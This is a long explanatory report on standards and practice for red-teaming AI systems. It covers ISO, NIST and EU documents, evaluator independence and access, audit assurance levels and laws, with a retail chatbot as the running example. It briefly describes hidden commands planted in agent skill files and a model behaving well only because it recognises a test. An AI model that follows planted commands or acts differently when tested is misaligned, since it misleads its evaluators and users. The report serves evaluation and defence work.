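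ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8* may be more useful to the retailer. It covers systems that generate text replies to text prompts, which is what most of the retailer's chatbot does, and it will contain requirements as well as guidance. Red teaming is one of its methods for assessing quality, in which it includes safety. But it builds on part 7, so a delay to part 7 could also delay part 8.

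#### NIST

The 2023 executive order that defined AI red-teaming also directed NIST to write guidelines for it. Ahmad and colleagues, writing for OpenAI, said those guidelines would draw partly on methods AI companies had already developed. NIST published AI 600-1 in July 2024.

AI 600-1 distinguishes red teams by who does the testing: members of the public, experts, a mixture of both, or people working with an AI system. It advises organisations to choose testers whose backgrounds suit the context in which people will use the product, and to analyse the results further before basing decisions or policies on them. Two teams could both follow this advice and still report rates that can't be compared.

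NIST's *Outline* (2025) describes a planned standard on testing, evaluation, verification and validation, and defines these four terms, which people often confuse. The table applies NIST's definitions to the chatbot.

| Term | Meaning | Example with the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Determining how far something meets stated criteria, by a documented method | Deciding whether the chatbot is ready for release |
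| Verification | Evaluation against the specification | Checking that the £50 refund cap works as the designers specified |
| Validation | Evaluation against the needs of the intended use | Checking that a £50 cap is low enough to prevent serious fraud |
| Testing | Measuring a characteristic by a strictly specified, repeatable procedure | Sending 500 fixed prompts and counting unjustified refunds |

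By these definitions, running a fixed set of attacks would count as testing. An expert who invents each attack after reading the chatbot's last reply would be evaluating the chatbot but not testing it, because nobody could specify the procedure in advance. According to Majumdar and colleagues, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency classes AI red teaming as a subset of all four activities.

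NIST notes that some common uses of "red teaming" in AI conflict with other uses in AI and in other fields, and it wants the planned standard to avoid such inconsistencies. It also warns against measuring only part of what matters. For example, if a company measures "system security" by the security of the model alone, its results won't cover the surrounding infrastructure. The retailer had this problem when its vendor tested a bare model behind a filter.

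The outline contains no detailed rules for any method because, NIST says, the field is changing too fast. NIST plans to put methods in an appendix it calls "necessarily incomplete". It wants evaluators to report what they could and couldn't measure, how uncertain their results are, and how long the results are likely to remain valid.

NIST planned to turn the outline into a draft and submit it to the US committee that deals with ISO and IEC on AI. If that committee proposes the draft and the international committee accepts it, members will develop the text in the usual way. NIST expects to have no more influence over the result than any ordinary contributor. A vendor that cites the outline as a NIST standard therefore misstates both its status and NIST's intentions.

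The other recent document, AI 800-2, is about automated benchmarks. In its February 2026 news item, NIST describes it as a draft recently released for public comment.

#### European documents

EN 304 223, from the European standards organisation ETSI, sets basic cybersecurity requirements for AI models and systems. Developers must test the security of what they release, and operators must test a system before deploying it, with the developer's support. The standard recommends using independent testers with relevant skills. The retailer would be an operator, so the developer's tests of the model wouldn't be enough to satisfy the standard.

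EN 304 223 is more useful in a contract than a guide would be, because much of it consists of requirements. But it covers security, and a chatbot can give a customer dangerous advice about cleaning a sofa without a security breach. A retailer could also meet the testing requirement by running a short, unimaginative exercise.

The EU's code for general-purpose AI is stricter about evidence. It applies to companies that develop the most powerful models, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce the underlying rules on August 2, 2026. The code lists adversarial testing among the suitable methods for studying a model. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, Appendix 3 requires evaluations to demonstrate three qualities:

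- Internal validity means that the result reflects the model's behaviour and not a mistake in the test, such as a judge that counts refusals as successes.
- External validity means that the result carries over to real use. A model that behaves well only because it has recognised the test would lack it.
- Reproducibility means that another team could repeat the evaluation and get a similar result, which takes a full record of the settings, attempts and judge.

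The retailer doesn't have to follow the code, but it could make the same three demands of any vendor. These demands would expose more weaknesses in the invented data sheet than a mapping to a list of risks would.

#### Guides for people who build applications

The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability*, from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, is for companies in roughly the retailer's position. The Network recommends it to evaluators who need to fit their measurements to a business objective. For example, a company that screens job applicants might care more about finding every strong candidate or about rejecting unqualified ones. The retailer similarly has to choose whether its filter should prioritize catching every fraud or never blocking an honest customer.

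Singapore's AI safety institute has also written about testing whole systems. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), Singapore's advice covers realistic test environments, representative data, and combinations of rules, AI models and people as judges. It also recommends measuring both the outcome and how the system reaches it. For example, a chatbot might correctly refuse a fraudulent refund, but only after looking up another customer's address.

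Japan's guide is more specifically about red teaming. It covers the process from recruiting a team and planning to checking the repairs. Testers first describe a risk to the particular system, then work out attacks that could cause it, much as Microsoft's red team starts from the impact. The guide offers the retailer more help with organising an exercise than any other government document in the table. OWASP's manual offers similar help but puts more emphasis on security, including whether an attack persists into later sessions.

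### International guidance that leaves red teaming out

In July 2026, the Network published its first best-practice document, which earlier sections cited on judges and uncertainty. *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2026) says it is for third-party evaluators and organisations that assess models on behalf of governments and businesses. These groups are the most likely to need an agreed red-teaming method.

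The document expressly excludes red-team testing, even kinds that can be automated, such as checking whether a model refuses harmful requests. It also excludes tests of agents but refers readers to other guidance on them. Both exclusions affect the retailer's chatbot because it faces attackers and uses a payment tool.

Leaving red teaming out of a first document doesn't prove that the Network's members disagree about it. The Network chose automated evaluations because it expects new evaluators to run them first, and it says it may cover the other areas later. Experts already agree on some parts of red teaming, such as the need for a threat model.

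Other evidence also suggests the method is unsettled. Earlier in 2026, after a meeting of Network members in San Diego, UK AISI reported a consensus that evaluators should test whole AI systems, but said there was no settled best practice for doing so. NIST considers the field too unstable for detailed rules. ISO's working group has the subject on its agenda but has not yet published anything. A vendor that claims to follow "the international standard for AI red teaming" is therefore citing a standard that doesn't exist yet or one on a different subject.

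Network members plan to work next on agreed practices for evaluating agents. Some have also written individually about questions red teams face. Canada's AI safety institute argues in ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?* that evaluators should give readers enough information to understand and trust a result. According to UK AISI's summary, the paper favours openness about a test's purpose and method but would allow evaluators to withhold dangerous details, including insights into jailbreaks. France's institute advises evaluators with few resources to ask which result would change a decision, then start with a light test to see whether a deeper one is worthwhile.

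### Asking experts what they agree on

Until a standard is finished, one way to make progress is to find out what experts already agree on. The RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method for this purpose in the late 1940s and early 1950s. Participants answer questions anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers, and answer again. The rounds continue until the panel converges or clearly won't.

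In 2026, an initiative called Evals-Consensus applied the Delphi method to AI evaluation. The newsletter *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) describes its protocol as functionally pre-registered, meaning the organisers committed to a procedure before they saw the answers. They sought views from people in governance, policy, academia, industry and evaluation. The *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) reports that by June they had completed a public consultation and the Delphi, and had published guidance on how to construct, document, maintain, use and report evaluations. Individuals and organisations from around the world signed a statement supporting the guidance.

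*Evaluation Cards* (2026) shows how researchers can draw up the list of proposals that a Delphi panel rates. Its reviewers searched more than 50 publications for any statement that recommended a practice, warned against one or set conditions on it. They included practices for designing, running, reporting and following up evaluations and audits. They grouped these statements for a later Delphi and stated that including a practice didn't mean endorsing it.

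A list drawn from publications will miss anything useful that experienced red-teamers do but nobody has written about. The panel won't see these practices unless someone adds them, and a public consultation can help with this.

The rule for declaring agreement also matters. A panel might have 40 members from AI developers, 10 auditors and 10 regulators, and adopt any practice that 75% of members support. A proposal backed by every developer and half of the auditors and regulators would pass with 50 of the 60 votes, while one backed by every auditor and regulator and half of the developers would fail with 40. Readers need the results for each group because a combined figure can hide a disagreement between the companies and the people who check them.

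*Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) lists other details that a Delphi study should report, including how the organisers defined an expert, when they had decided to stop, and how many people dropped out between rounds. Its model is a study by Campbell in which 20 security practitioners took three rounds to agree on defences against social engineering (tricking people into breaking security rules).

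The same paper cautions that a Delphi study can show only what experts agree on. Campbell's panel agreed that certain defences were good, but that doesn't show how many attacks the defences would stop. Likewise, a panel might agree that ten attempts per goal are enough, and criminals who made 1,000 attempts would still get through.

For reporting practices, though, users mostly need agreement. If every red team states its attempt budget the same way, readers can compare their results, even if another way would have been just as good.

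### The case for standards

Small differences in method can change results substantially. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* reports that scores on nominally the same evaluation can vary by as much as 20 percentage points. In one case, researchers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, found conflicting scores for the same model on the same benchmark and, after a long investigation, traced the conflict to different test software.

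Red teaming has even more room for such differences, since testers can vary the attacks, the attempt budget and the judge. A standard could require teams to disclose these choices, though it couldn't make every team equally skilled. The forum post *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes a quicker alternative, in which AI companies agree on methods for running public benchmarks and publish the results in a report they all sign. Companies could also give their private tests to an outside organisation, which would run them on many developers' models.

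Shared terms would also help, because the retailer's chatbot depends on a model developer, a software supplier and perhaps a security vendor. If each means something different by "red-teamed", the retailer could pay all three for testing without anyone testing the refund function. NIST expects shared terms to simplify a company's internal decisions and its dealings with suppliers.

Buyers can also write standards into their contracts. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, points out that many governments and development organisations can't afford the most advanced evaluations. It argues that minimum standards would let them set expectations when they buy AI products. Even if part 7 contains only guidance, the retailer could make it binding by contract and refuse to pay testers who don't follow it.

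Auditors need standards for a similar reason. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes evaluating a company against relevant standards in its definition of an audit. Without a standard for red teaming, an auditor has to rely on the company's own promises or on personal judgement, and two auditors could reach different conclusions from the same records.

### The objection from delay

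Critics of standardisation can point to how quickly attacks go out of date. By August 2026, ISO's project on red teaming had been running for 16 months. During that time, OpenAI released GPT‑5.1, which one class of attack nearly always beat, and GPT‑5.6 Sol, which usually resisted it. If the committee had put that attack into a standard in 2025, companies would now be spending money on a test that reveals little about their latest models, while attackers used other methods.

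A standard that is updated slowly can do harm as well as waste money. Once a contract lists specific attacks, vendors have a reason to train their products against those attacks, and a retailer may stop looking for other weaknesses once its chatbot has passed.

The usual reply is that a standard can specify the process without specifying the attacks. Testers will need to state a threat model, record every attempt, check the judge against human labels and retest after an update, whatever new attacks appear. NIST's outline and the scope of ISO's part 7 take roughly this approach. A standard could also require testers to add recent attacks before each exercise, without naming any.

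MLCommons, an industry group, already does something similar with its safety benchmark, AILuminate, keeping prompts in reserve to replace old ones, according to MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). MINT also describes a trial involving Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, in which Google researchers say the company couldn't see the evaluator's prompts. The collaborators published the method, so outsiders could examine how the test worked while the prompts stayed secret, but they didn't publish a score for the model.

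This reply works well for attack lists, but processes go out of date too. A procedure written for chatbots in 2023 might have required testers to open a new session for every attempt, which would miss an attack hidden in an agent's memory. ISO reviews its technical specifications within three years, and by then testers may be dealing with kinds of product that the specification wasn't written for.

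A process standard also can't guarantee a strong test. The retailer's testers could write a threat model, log 300 weak attacks, validate their judge and file a report that meets every requirement. To rule this out, the standard would need to require evidence of the testers' ability, such as the share of planted flaws they found in a copy of the chatbot. That requirement wouldn't name any attacks, so new ones wouldn't make it obsolete. However, someone would have to plant harder flaws as testers and their tools improved.

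## What makes an evaluator or a standard independent

A retailer that can't judge a red team's work might ask for a report from an independent evaluator. An evaluator may be called independent merely because it is a separate company from the vendor, even if the vendor paid for the test, picked the attacks, set the deadline and kept the right to withhold the results. Independence has at least six parts, and an evaluator can have some without the others.

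| Part | Question for the evaluator | An answer that should worry the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Who controls you? | The vendor's parent company owns 40% of the shares |
| Payment | What would you lose by criticising the product? | A larger contract to install it for other customers |
| Choice of method | Who picked the attacks? | The vendor, from those its filter was built to stop |
| Access | What could you see and use? | The public chat window, with a limit of 50 messages a day |
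| Time | How long did you have? | One week, after asking for four |
| Freedom to publish | Who decides what the public sees? | The vendor's lawyers |

Even respected evaluators rarely have good answers to all six.

### SecureBio's four days with GPT-6 Astra

SecureBio, a non-profit, tests whether AI models have biological knowledge and skills that could help someone cause serious harm. It belongs to the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group that publishes AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions for outside evaluations. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) credits the December 4, 2025 version to Conrad Stosz, Karson Elmgren and others. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists SecureBio, RAND and Transluce among the forum's eight founding members and reports that the European AI Office has endorsed key provisions of AEF-1.

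AEF-1 covers access and resources, conflicts of interest, control over the analysis, openness about methods, and the protection of sensitive information. SecureBio has published an account of how it meets these conditions. No AI developer has financial or organisational control over its assessments. Developers sometimes pay its costs, but never on condition of a particular result. SecureBio chooses the methods, and it asks for versions of the model without safety filters or safety training as well as versions close to the planned release. The developer sees the report before publication and can have confidential business information removed, but not bad results. If SecureBio withholds anything, it says whether the omission affects its conclusions.

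These are strong terms, but SecureBio can't set the timetable alone. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with GPT-6 Astra before releasing it. AEF-1 says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio narrowed its assessment and got four business days, according to a disclosure that NPR reported.

A shorter test is weaker evidence, particularly if it finds nothing. If one adaptive campaign by a specialist takes two working days, four days allow two campaigns and 20 days allow ten. When every campaign fails, the chance that another would succeed could still be as high as 78% after two campaigns, compared with 26% after ten. An evaluator with enough specialists could run several campaigns at once, but few evaluators have many specialists available.

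The disclosure at least lets readers discount the results accordingly. But AEF-1 is voluntary, and SecureBio adopted it and still didn't get the other 16 days.

Other evaluators have faced similar deadlines. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) notes that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 from April 2 to April 9, 2026, with the filter on biological content switched off. The model beat every human expert score on SecureBio's knowledge tests, but the results on longer practical tasks were less conclusive. A short deadline probably affects those longer tasks first, though SecureBio may have had other reasons for caution.

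Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice of a test. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said AI companies have all the bargaining power and can almost dictate terms.

Evaluators wrote AEF-1, and they benefit from a rule that gives them more time. The 20-day figure would be more convincing if they published the day they made each finding. If most of the serious findings came after the first week, developers would have trouble defending a four-day test.

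### METR's account of its own incentives

METR, another founding member of the forum, is a non-profit that evaluates advanced models. In one report, it disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of AI companies' products "incentivize a cordial relationship with AI companies". It says it takes no other payment from the companies or their employees and has autonomy over its research methods.

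METR's statement shows why taking no money from developers doesn't by itself make an evaluator independent. Early access to a model is also valuable to an evaluator, and a developer can withhold it next time if the evaluator publishes a harsh report.

METR also disclosed personal ties. It works in a research centre that also hosts some AI company staff, and some people on the project had close relationships with company employees. It has since adopted a conflict-of-interest policy under which it weighs the skills it needs against possible bias. These ties don't show that METR softened a finding, but they make any mistake more likely to favour the companies.

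Other ties could push an evaluator the opposite way. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for being close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. Many of its members consider advanced AI a grave danger. Donors who share that fear could make an evaluator more likely to believe an alarming result, just as a developer's goodwill could make it more likely to believe a reassuring one. An evaluator with both kinds of tie isn't automatically neutral, because the two pressures may not be equally strong.

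METR once had much less freedom to publish. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, it asked people not to say that it had "audited" OpenAI's GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude. Its confidentiality agreements gave it no right to share its findings outside the companies. It also lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation, and nobody formally expected its findings to affect the release. A developer could still truthfully have said that an outside non-profit had tested its model.

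### Accenture inside Anthropic

In mid-September 2026, Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside Anthropic with access similar to an employee's. NPR calls this the field's first embedded evaluation partnership. Accenture also works with a different part of Anthropic to get businesses to adopt Anthropic's AI tools.

Accenture's evaluators should therefore see far more than SecureBio could in four days, but their employer has more to lose from a bad report. The two companies' press releases didn't mention the potential conflict of interest. Anthropic did not respond to NPR's request for comment, and Accenture referred NPR to the press releases.

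The seriousness of the conflict depends on how much each contract is worth. Suppose a consulting firm earns $5 million a year from the evaluation and $200 million a year from promoting the developer's products. A report that hurt sales of those products could cost the firm far more than its evaluation fee. The firm could separate the two teams and keep the evaluators' pay independent of sales. This would protect the individual evaluators, but the executives above them would still see the revenue from both.

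The same problem arose in accounting, where Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron before its collapse in 2001 and also earned consulting fees from it. For AI, Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* recommends learning from Germany's TÜV organisations, which inspect cars and machinery, and setting up trusted assessors before the first disaster. German car owners pay for their own inspections, so payment by the inspected party doesn't necessarily compromise a test. But the law requires these inspections, and owners don't set the standards their cars must meet.

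When a company sets the terms of outside access, it can give researchers less than it promised. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he would give outside researchers "employee level" access. The pilot programme that followed appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

### How much confidence an audit deserves

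Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence readers can place in an audit of a company that builds advanced AI.

| Level | What the auditors can assess | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly a particular system, with heavy reliance on what the company tells them | The best existing practice, and the recommended starting point |
| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, with more confidential information and less reliance on its statements | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
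| AAL-3 | The company's systems and processes, with still fewer assumptions | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | All of this, well enough to rule out any deception that would matter | Not yet feasible |

The levels describe how sure the auditors are of their findings, not how safe the company is. An AAL-2 audit could conclude with good evidence that a developer's safeguards are terrible. A favorable AAL-1 report depends partly on the company having told the truth, for example about whether the auditors tested the same model that customers will use.

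Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover the whole company because a model can cause harm even if it is never released. A laboratory may use a new model internally for months, or fail to protect the model's weights from theft. A red team that tests only the released chatbot would miss both problems. Brundage and colleagues also want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to expire automatically when those conditions change.

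One proposal for keeping auditors independent includes disclosure of financial relationships and waiting periods before people move between auditors and AI companies in either direction. It also calls for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

Another safeguard is standard terms of engagement, which would stop companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor. Shopping around can mislead readers even if every auditor is honest. Suppose each auditor has a 20% chance of missing a serious flaw, and their mistakes are independent. If a company asks five auditors for a draft opinion and publishes the most favourable, there is a 67% chance that the published opinion misses the flaw.

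Brundage and colleagues also propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US board that oversees accounting firms, with the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. Several of the paper's many co-authors work at evaluators such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which might get some of the extra auditing work. That is a reason to ask whether cheaper checks would be enough, but it doesn't undermine the paper's observation that most outside assessments still rely on public information and publicly available products.

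### Whether wider access gives better answers

Charnock and colleagues argue that wider access makes evaluators less likely to miss a dangerous ability or overstate one. They divide access into what evaluators can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have. They define three levels, AL1 to AL3, whose names are easy to confuse with Brundage and colleagues' AALs.

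At AL1, evaluators send prompts, read the outputs and receive minimal information about the model. At AL2, they receive substantial information and limited access to the model's internal workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible words. At AL3, they receive comprehensive information from the developer and can examine the model's full internal state and retrain it.

Access to a model's word probabilities helps evaluators measure rare failures. Suppose a model gives one particular forbidden answer once in 10,000 runs. An evaluator who can only read the outputs has about a 3% chance of seeing it in 300 runs. With the probabilities, the evaluator can supply the forbidden text, look up how likely the model is to produce each successive word, and multiply the results to get the chance of that exact answer. This doesn't include the chance of other wordings that would be just as harmful.

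Retraining helps when a model refuses every question about making a poison, because the refusals don't show whether it knows the answer.

Overstated dangers usually have a different cause, which is too little time or context. An evaluator might get an alarming answer once, on the last afternoon, with settings customers can't use. With another week and a description of the finished product's safeguards, the evaluator could repeat the test and check whether customers could get the same answer. A developer that believes outsiders exaggerate its models' dangers therefore has its own reason to give them more access.

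#### The security objection

The same access could help thieves and rivals. Charnock and colleagues cite earlier research that used word probabilities to work out details of a model's size and design. Evaluators who study the safety filters learn how to get past them, and someone could steal or leak their notes. A dishonest evaluator could use a version without safeguards to plan a cyberattack. Even an honest one who works for several developers may carry know-how from one to another. Supervising this access also takes time from staff who may be busy preparing the release.

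Other industries manage comparable risks. Developers could let evaluators run approved analyses through a controlled interface without copying the weights. They could also log everything evaluators do, give them accounts that expire, and keep the most sensitive documents in an on-site reading room. A single contact at the developer would reduce the burden on everyone else. More ambitious technical protections exist, but Charnock and colleagues say these protections need to become more efficient on large computations before companies can rely on them at scale.

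Charnock and colleagues suggest that the benefits of wider access might outweigh the drawbacks, because companies already volunteer for outside assessments. This argument isn't strong, because volunteering suggests only that companies find the current, limited assessments worthwhile, not that they would gain from letting outsiders retrain their models. Members of the public may benefit most when a missed danger comes to light, and a company has less reason to count their gains than its own.

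*Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), published by the British defence and security research institute RUSI with funding from Google, compares types of access with the risks they create and discusses controls to make deeper access safer. It treats these controls as a way to strengthen outsiders' access, though a reader might expect a developer-funded study of security risks to argue against such access. Its list of threats still deserves a check by someone with a different source of funding.

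### Who writes the standards

The six questions also apply to the people who write a standard. Here, payment means who funds the drafting, access means who can read and comment on the drafts, and choice of method means who decides what counts as good practice.

OWASP does well on access, since it released a draft of its red-teaming manual for public comment. It does less well on payment, because its sponsors include AI security companies, some of which also contribute to its guidance. A volunteer employed by a scanner company may sincerely believe that every business needs a scanner. The retailer can look for recommendations that would cost the contributors' employers money, such as using a free tool when it is good enough, and be more suspicious of a guide that has none.

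The Frontier Model Forum (2025), which leading AI developers fund, reports on how its member companies approach outside assessment. The Forum says that such assessments can confirm a company's claims, add independence and supply missing expertise. It recommends them "where appropriate", though the developer usually decides when that is. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors set their own measures and criteria instead of only checking the ones a company has picked.

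OpenAI's May 2026 guidance for outside evaluators raises the question of independence directly, because the company is advising the people who evaluate it. Some of the advice is probably right. OpenAI knows how its models use tools and which settings bring out their best performance, so an evaluator who ignored the advice might badly underestimate a model. But following all of it would limit the evaluator to tests that OpenAI had thought of.

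Private certifiers can have financial reasons to make their tests harder or easier. The AI Underwriting Company is behind AIUC-1, a scheme for certifying AI agents, and its business also involves insuring them. An insurer that has to pay when a certified agent causes damage has a good reason to want a difficult test, while a certifier that earns a fee for each certificate and bears none of the losses has a reason to want an easy one. Before relying on a certificate, the retailer should ask who would pay for a failure and how many applicants the scheme has turned down.

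#### Why interested experts are still needed

Removing everyone with an interest would also remove most of the people who understand the subject. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a non-profit that has promoted laws on outside verification, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluations for the British government, said that people with enough expertise will probably have crossed paths in their careers.

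Practitioners learn things on the job that outsiders would struggle to guess. METR knew from its own contracts how a confidentiality agreement could keep a test from the public. Microsoft's researchers could explain what was wrong with comparisons of attack success rates partly because they work with such rates. Outsiders such as retired judges would have no commercial conflicts, but they might approve a rule that evaluators could satisfy without learning anything about the model.

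A better arrangement is to let experts with a stake in the outcome propose and explain the rules, but give a large share of the votes to people who have to rely on the results. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher, pointed out to NPR that academics, public agencies and civil society groups can also carry out evaluations. A committee can then compare their work with the vendors' experience.

### What laws and pledges require

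On September 29, 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed a White House accord pledging to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their companies' safety practices. The pledge is voluntary, and a company could argue that an evaluator still counts as independent if it has a sales partnership with another part of the company.

NPR reported around the same time that no law requires outside evaluations or specifies how extensive they should be. This seems to contradict Illinois's SB 315, which requires an audit, unless NPR meant only tests of AI models. An auditor can check whether a developer followed its own safety plan just by reading records and interviewing staff. A company in Illinois could therefore satisfy an audit requirement of this kind without any outside red teaming of its models.

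The EU's code of practice goes further on access. Companies that sign it agree to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. Charnock and colleagues point out that the code doesn't say what "appropriate" means in practice, and they propose their three levels as an answer. According to NPR, the AI Act recommends using outside evaluators but doesn't require it. The European Commission has been consulting experts on how independent and qualified those evaluators should be.

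The Commission can also evaluate models itself, and an EU regulation of August 2026 covers how. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, analysed the draft in April. The draft listed access to a model's weights and the infrastructure that runs it, as well as every level of access that the developer gives its own employees. The AI Act mentions only software interfaces and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The institute welcomed the detail because it would reduce the risk of long legal disputes, though only the final wording binds developers.

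A regulator with these powers doesn't need a developer's goodwill to get access to the next model, so it avoids the pressure METR described. It still needs staff with the expertise to work with the weights.

California's legislature has considered two approaches. As introduced in 2025, AB 1405 would have made AI auditors enrol with a state agency and given the public a way to report their misconduct. SB 813, also introduced that year, would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. In its original form, the bill would also have given developers of certified models a defence against some lawsuits over injuries and property damage. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reported in October that California and dozens of countries wanted mandatory AI audits while lawmakers were still learning about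 the pitfalls.

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could overlook the most important causes of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. Its example of poor design is a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. The law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

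The original version of SB 813 shows how a certification scheme could end up protecting companies. Suppose a customer follows advice from the retailer's chatbot on removing a stain, breathes in poisonous gas and sues the company that built the underlying model. If the model was certified, the developer could use the certificate as a defence even if the certifier had never tested questions about cleaning products, so a lax certifier would leave the customer worse off than no certifier.

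## How to weigh vendor guidance against independent standards

A buyer has to weigh each of a vendor's claims separately, even when several appear in the same document, because a vendor can be more reliable on some questions than on others. NVIDIA knows better than any standards committee how to run Garak, but nobody should rely on the company to decide whether its own guardrails are safer than a rival's.

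| Claim | Strongest source | What adds weight | What takes weight away |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attack exists | Whoever can demonstrate it, often a vendor or researcher | Someone else repeats it on the buyer's own system | No transcript, or a test with the safeguards off |
| This is how to run a tool | The tool's maker | Open code, and instructions for the current version | Advice that mostly leads to a paid upgrade |
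| A failure is common or rare | A measurement on the buyer's own system by someone with no stake in the result | Representative inputs, exact counts and a judge that people have checked | A percentage without the number of attempts |
| One product is safer than another | An independent test of both products together | The same goals and attempts, with the judge checked on each product | One of the sellers ran the test |
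| A product meets a legal duty | The law and the regulator that enforces it | Advice that names the provision and the evidence | A vendor's mapping with nothing behind it |

A vendor can show that an attack exists with a single example that others can reproduce, so its motives matter little. Standards are usually a weaker source on which attacks exist because a committee can list only the attacks it has heard of.

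The same example is very weak evidence of how often the system fails. Suppose a tester sends 520 independent prompts and gets one failure. By Kaur's formula, that result is nearly seven times as likely if the system's failure rate is 0.5% as if it is 1%. At 1%, the tester would expect about five failures. A vendor with one alarming transcript from a long test has proved that the attack exists, but may also have evidence that it rarely succeeds.

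A standard can specify which counts a tester must report, though it can't supply a failure rate. Kaur shows why the choice of counts matters, using Anthropic's model card for Claude 2. Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 prompts drew a response more harmful than a standard refusal. It had collected five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, but didn't report how many of these were harmful. Readers can estimate what share of such prompts can cause a failure (between 0.3% and 3.1%), but not how often a user would see one.

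Comparisons between products need the most evidence. Chouldechova and colleagues want the judge's performance reported for each system, and the samples also have to be large. If one system fails on 1% of prompts and another on 0.5%, a tester needs about 3,700 prompts per system for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, according to Kaur. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, even an independent body would detect it only 23% of the time.

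*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) tells assessors to identify which regulations apply to a system and then check whether it complies. Regulations differ between industries and countries, so a vendor that sells the same scan to hospitals and insurers is unlikely to have checked compliance with all of them.

### When the sources are silent, disagree or copy each other

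Vendors often publish guidance on a new kind of system before any standard covers it. One example is agent skills, which are sets of instruction files that prepare an agent for a particular task. An attacker can hide commands in those files, and Cisco, NVIDIA and Tencent all offer scanners for skills. But *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the July guidance from the international network NAAIMES, excludes both red teaming and agents.

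*SkillSecurer* (2026) gave all three scanners the same skill files with planted commands. It then checked whether their warnings concerned the planted command or unrelated text, because a scanner can flag a bad file for the wrong reason. This check was automated, and human reviewers agreed with 52 of the 64 verdicts they reviewed. *SkillSecurer* also proposes its own tool, so someone else should repeat the comparison.

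A buyer can use the same method without waiting for a standard. Vendor guidance is good enough to start testing, and the general advice in existing standards, such as stating a threat model and checking the judge, still applies. But a vendor's "pass" means little when nobody outside the company has agreed on what passing requires.

If a standard and a vendor's guidance conflict, they may be testing for different things. A vendor might send its attacks straight to the model, while OWASP calls for sending them through the same filters as in the finished product. The vendor's test shows what would happen if the filters failed, and OWASP's shows what an attacker could do today.

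When vendor guidance and an independent standard really conflict, the buyer should compare the reasons for each. OWASP tells testers to run each test several times because a model's output varies, which anyone can confirm in an hour. A vendor that recommends a single run would need to show that its target always responds the same way. But if a vendor can repeat an attack that a standard doesn't mention, the buyer should believe the vendor. If a law or contract requires the standard's method, the buyer has to use it and can add the vendor's.

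Agreement between two vendors is much weaker evidence if they took their attacks from the same source. In the earlier example, a clean result from a good team was nine times as likely for a safe system as for an unsafe one. Two independent clean results would be 81 times as likely, but two clean results from the same copied attacks would still be only about nine times as likely.

Copying can be hard to detect by measuring how much two sets of prompts differ. Kaur calls AdvBench and HarmBench partly redundant, although by Kaur's measurements they differ from each other about as much as from ordinary queries. It is better to search the two vendors' prompts for identical sentences and shared typos, and to ask whether both vendors use the same judge.

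Finally, an independent evaluator may have had less access than the vendor. This weakens a report of no flaws much more than a report of a flaw. An outsider who gets an unauthorised payment through the public chat has shown that it can happen, even if they could see little else. Finding nothing there doesn't rule out a flaw that any employee could spot.

Kim and colleagues grade "inadequate access" separately from failing to meet basic expectations. A buyer should likewise treat a report limited by inadequate access as missing evidence. The vendor's own tests may then be the best evidence available, and an outsider can make them more trustworthy by choosing the inputs, watching the run and rescoring the logs.

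### An insurer's claims assistant

A hypothetical insurer has built an assistant that reads claim forms and invoices and can pay small claims. It has 40 tester-days to find out whether the assistant can safely pay these claims without a person's approval. A vendor offers, for a separate fee, an automated scan of 10,000 prompts that it describes as complete. OWASP's guide calls for tests of the whole system, including the route that documents take into it.

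#### Deciding whether to buy the scan

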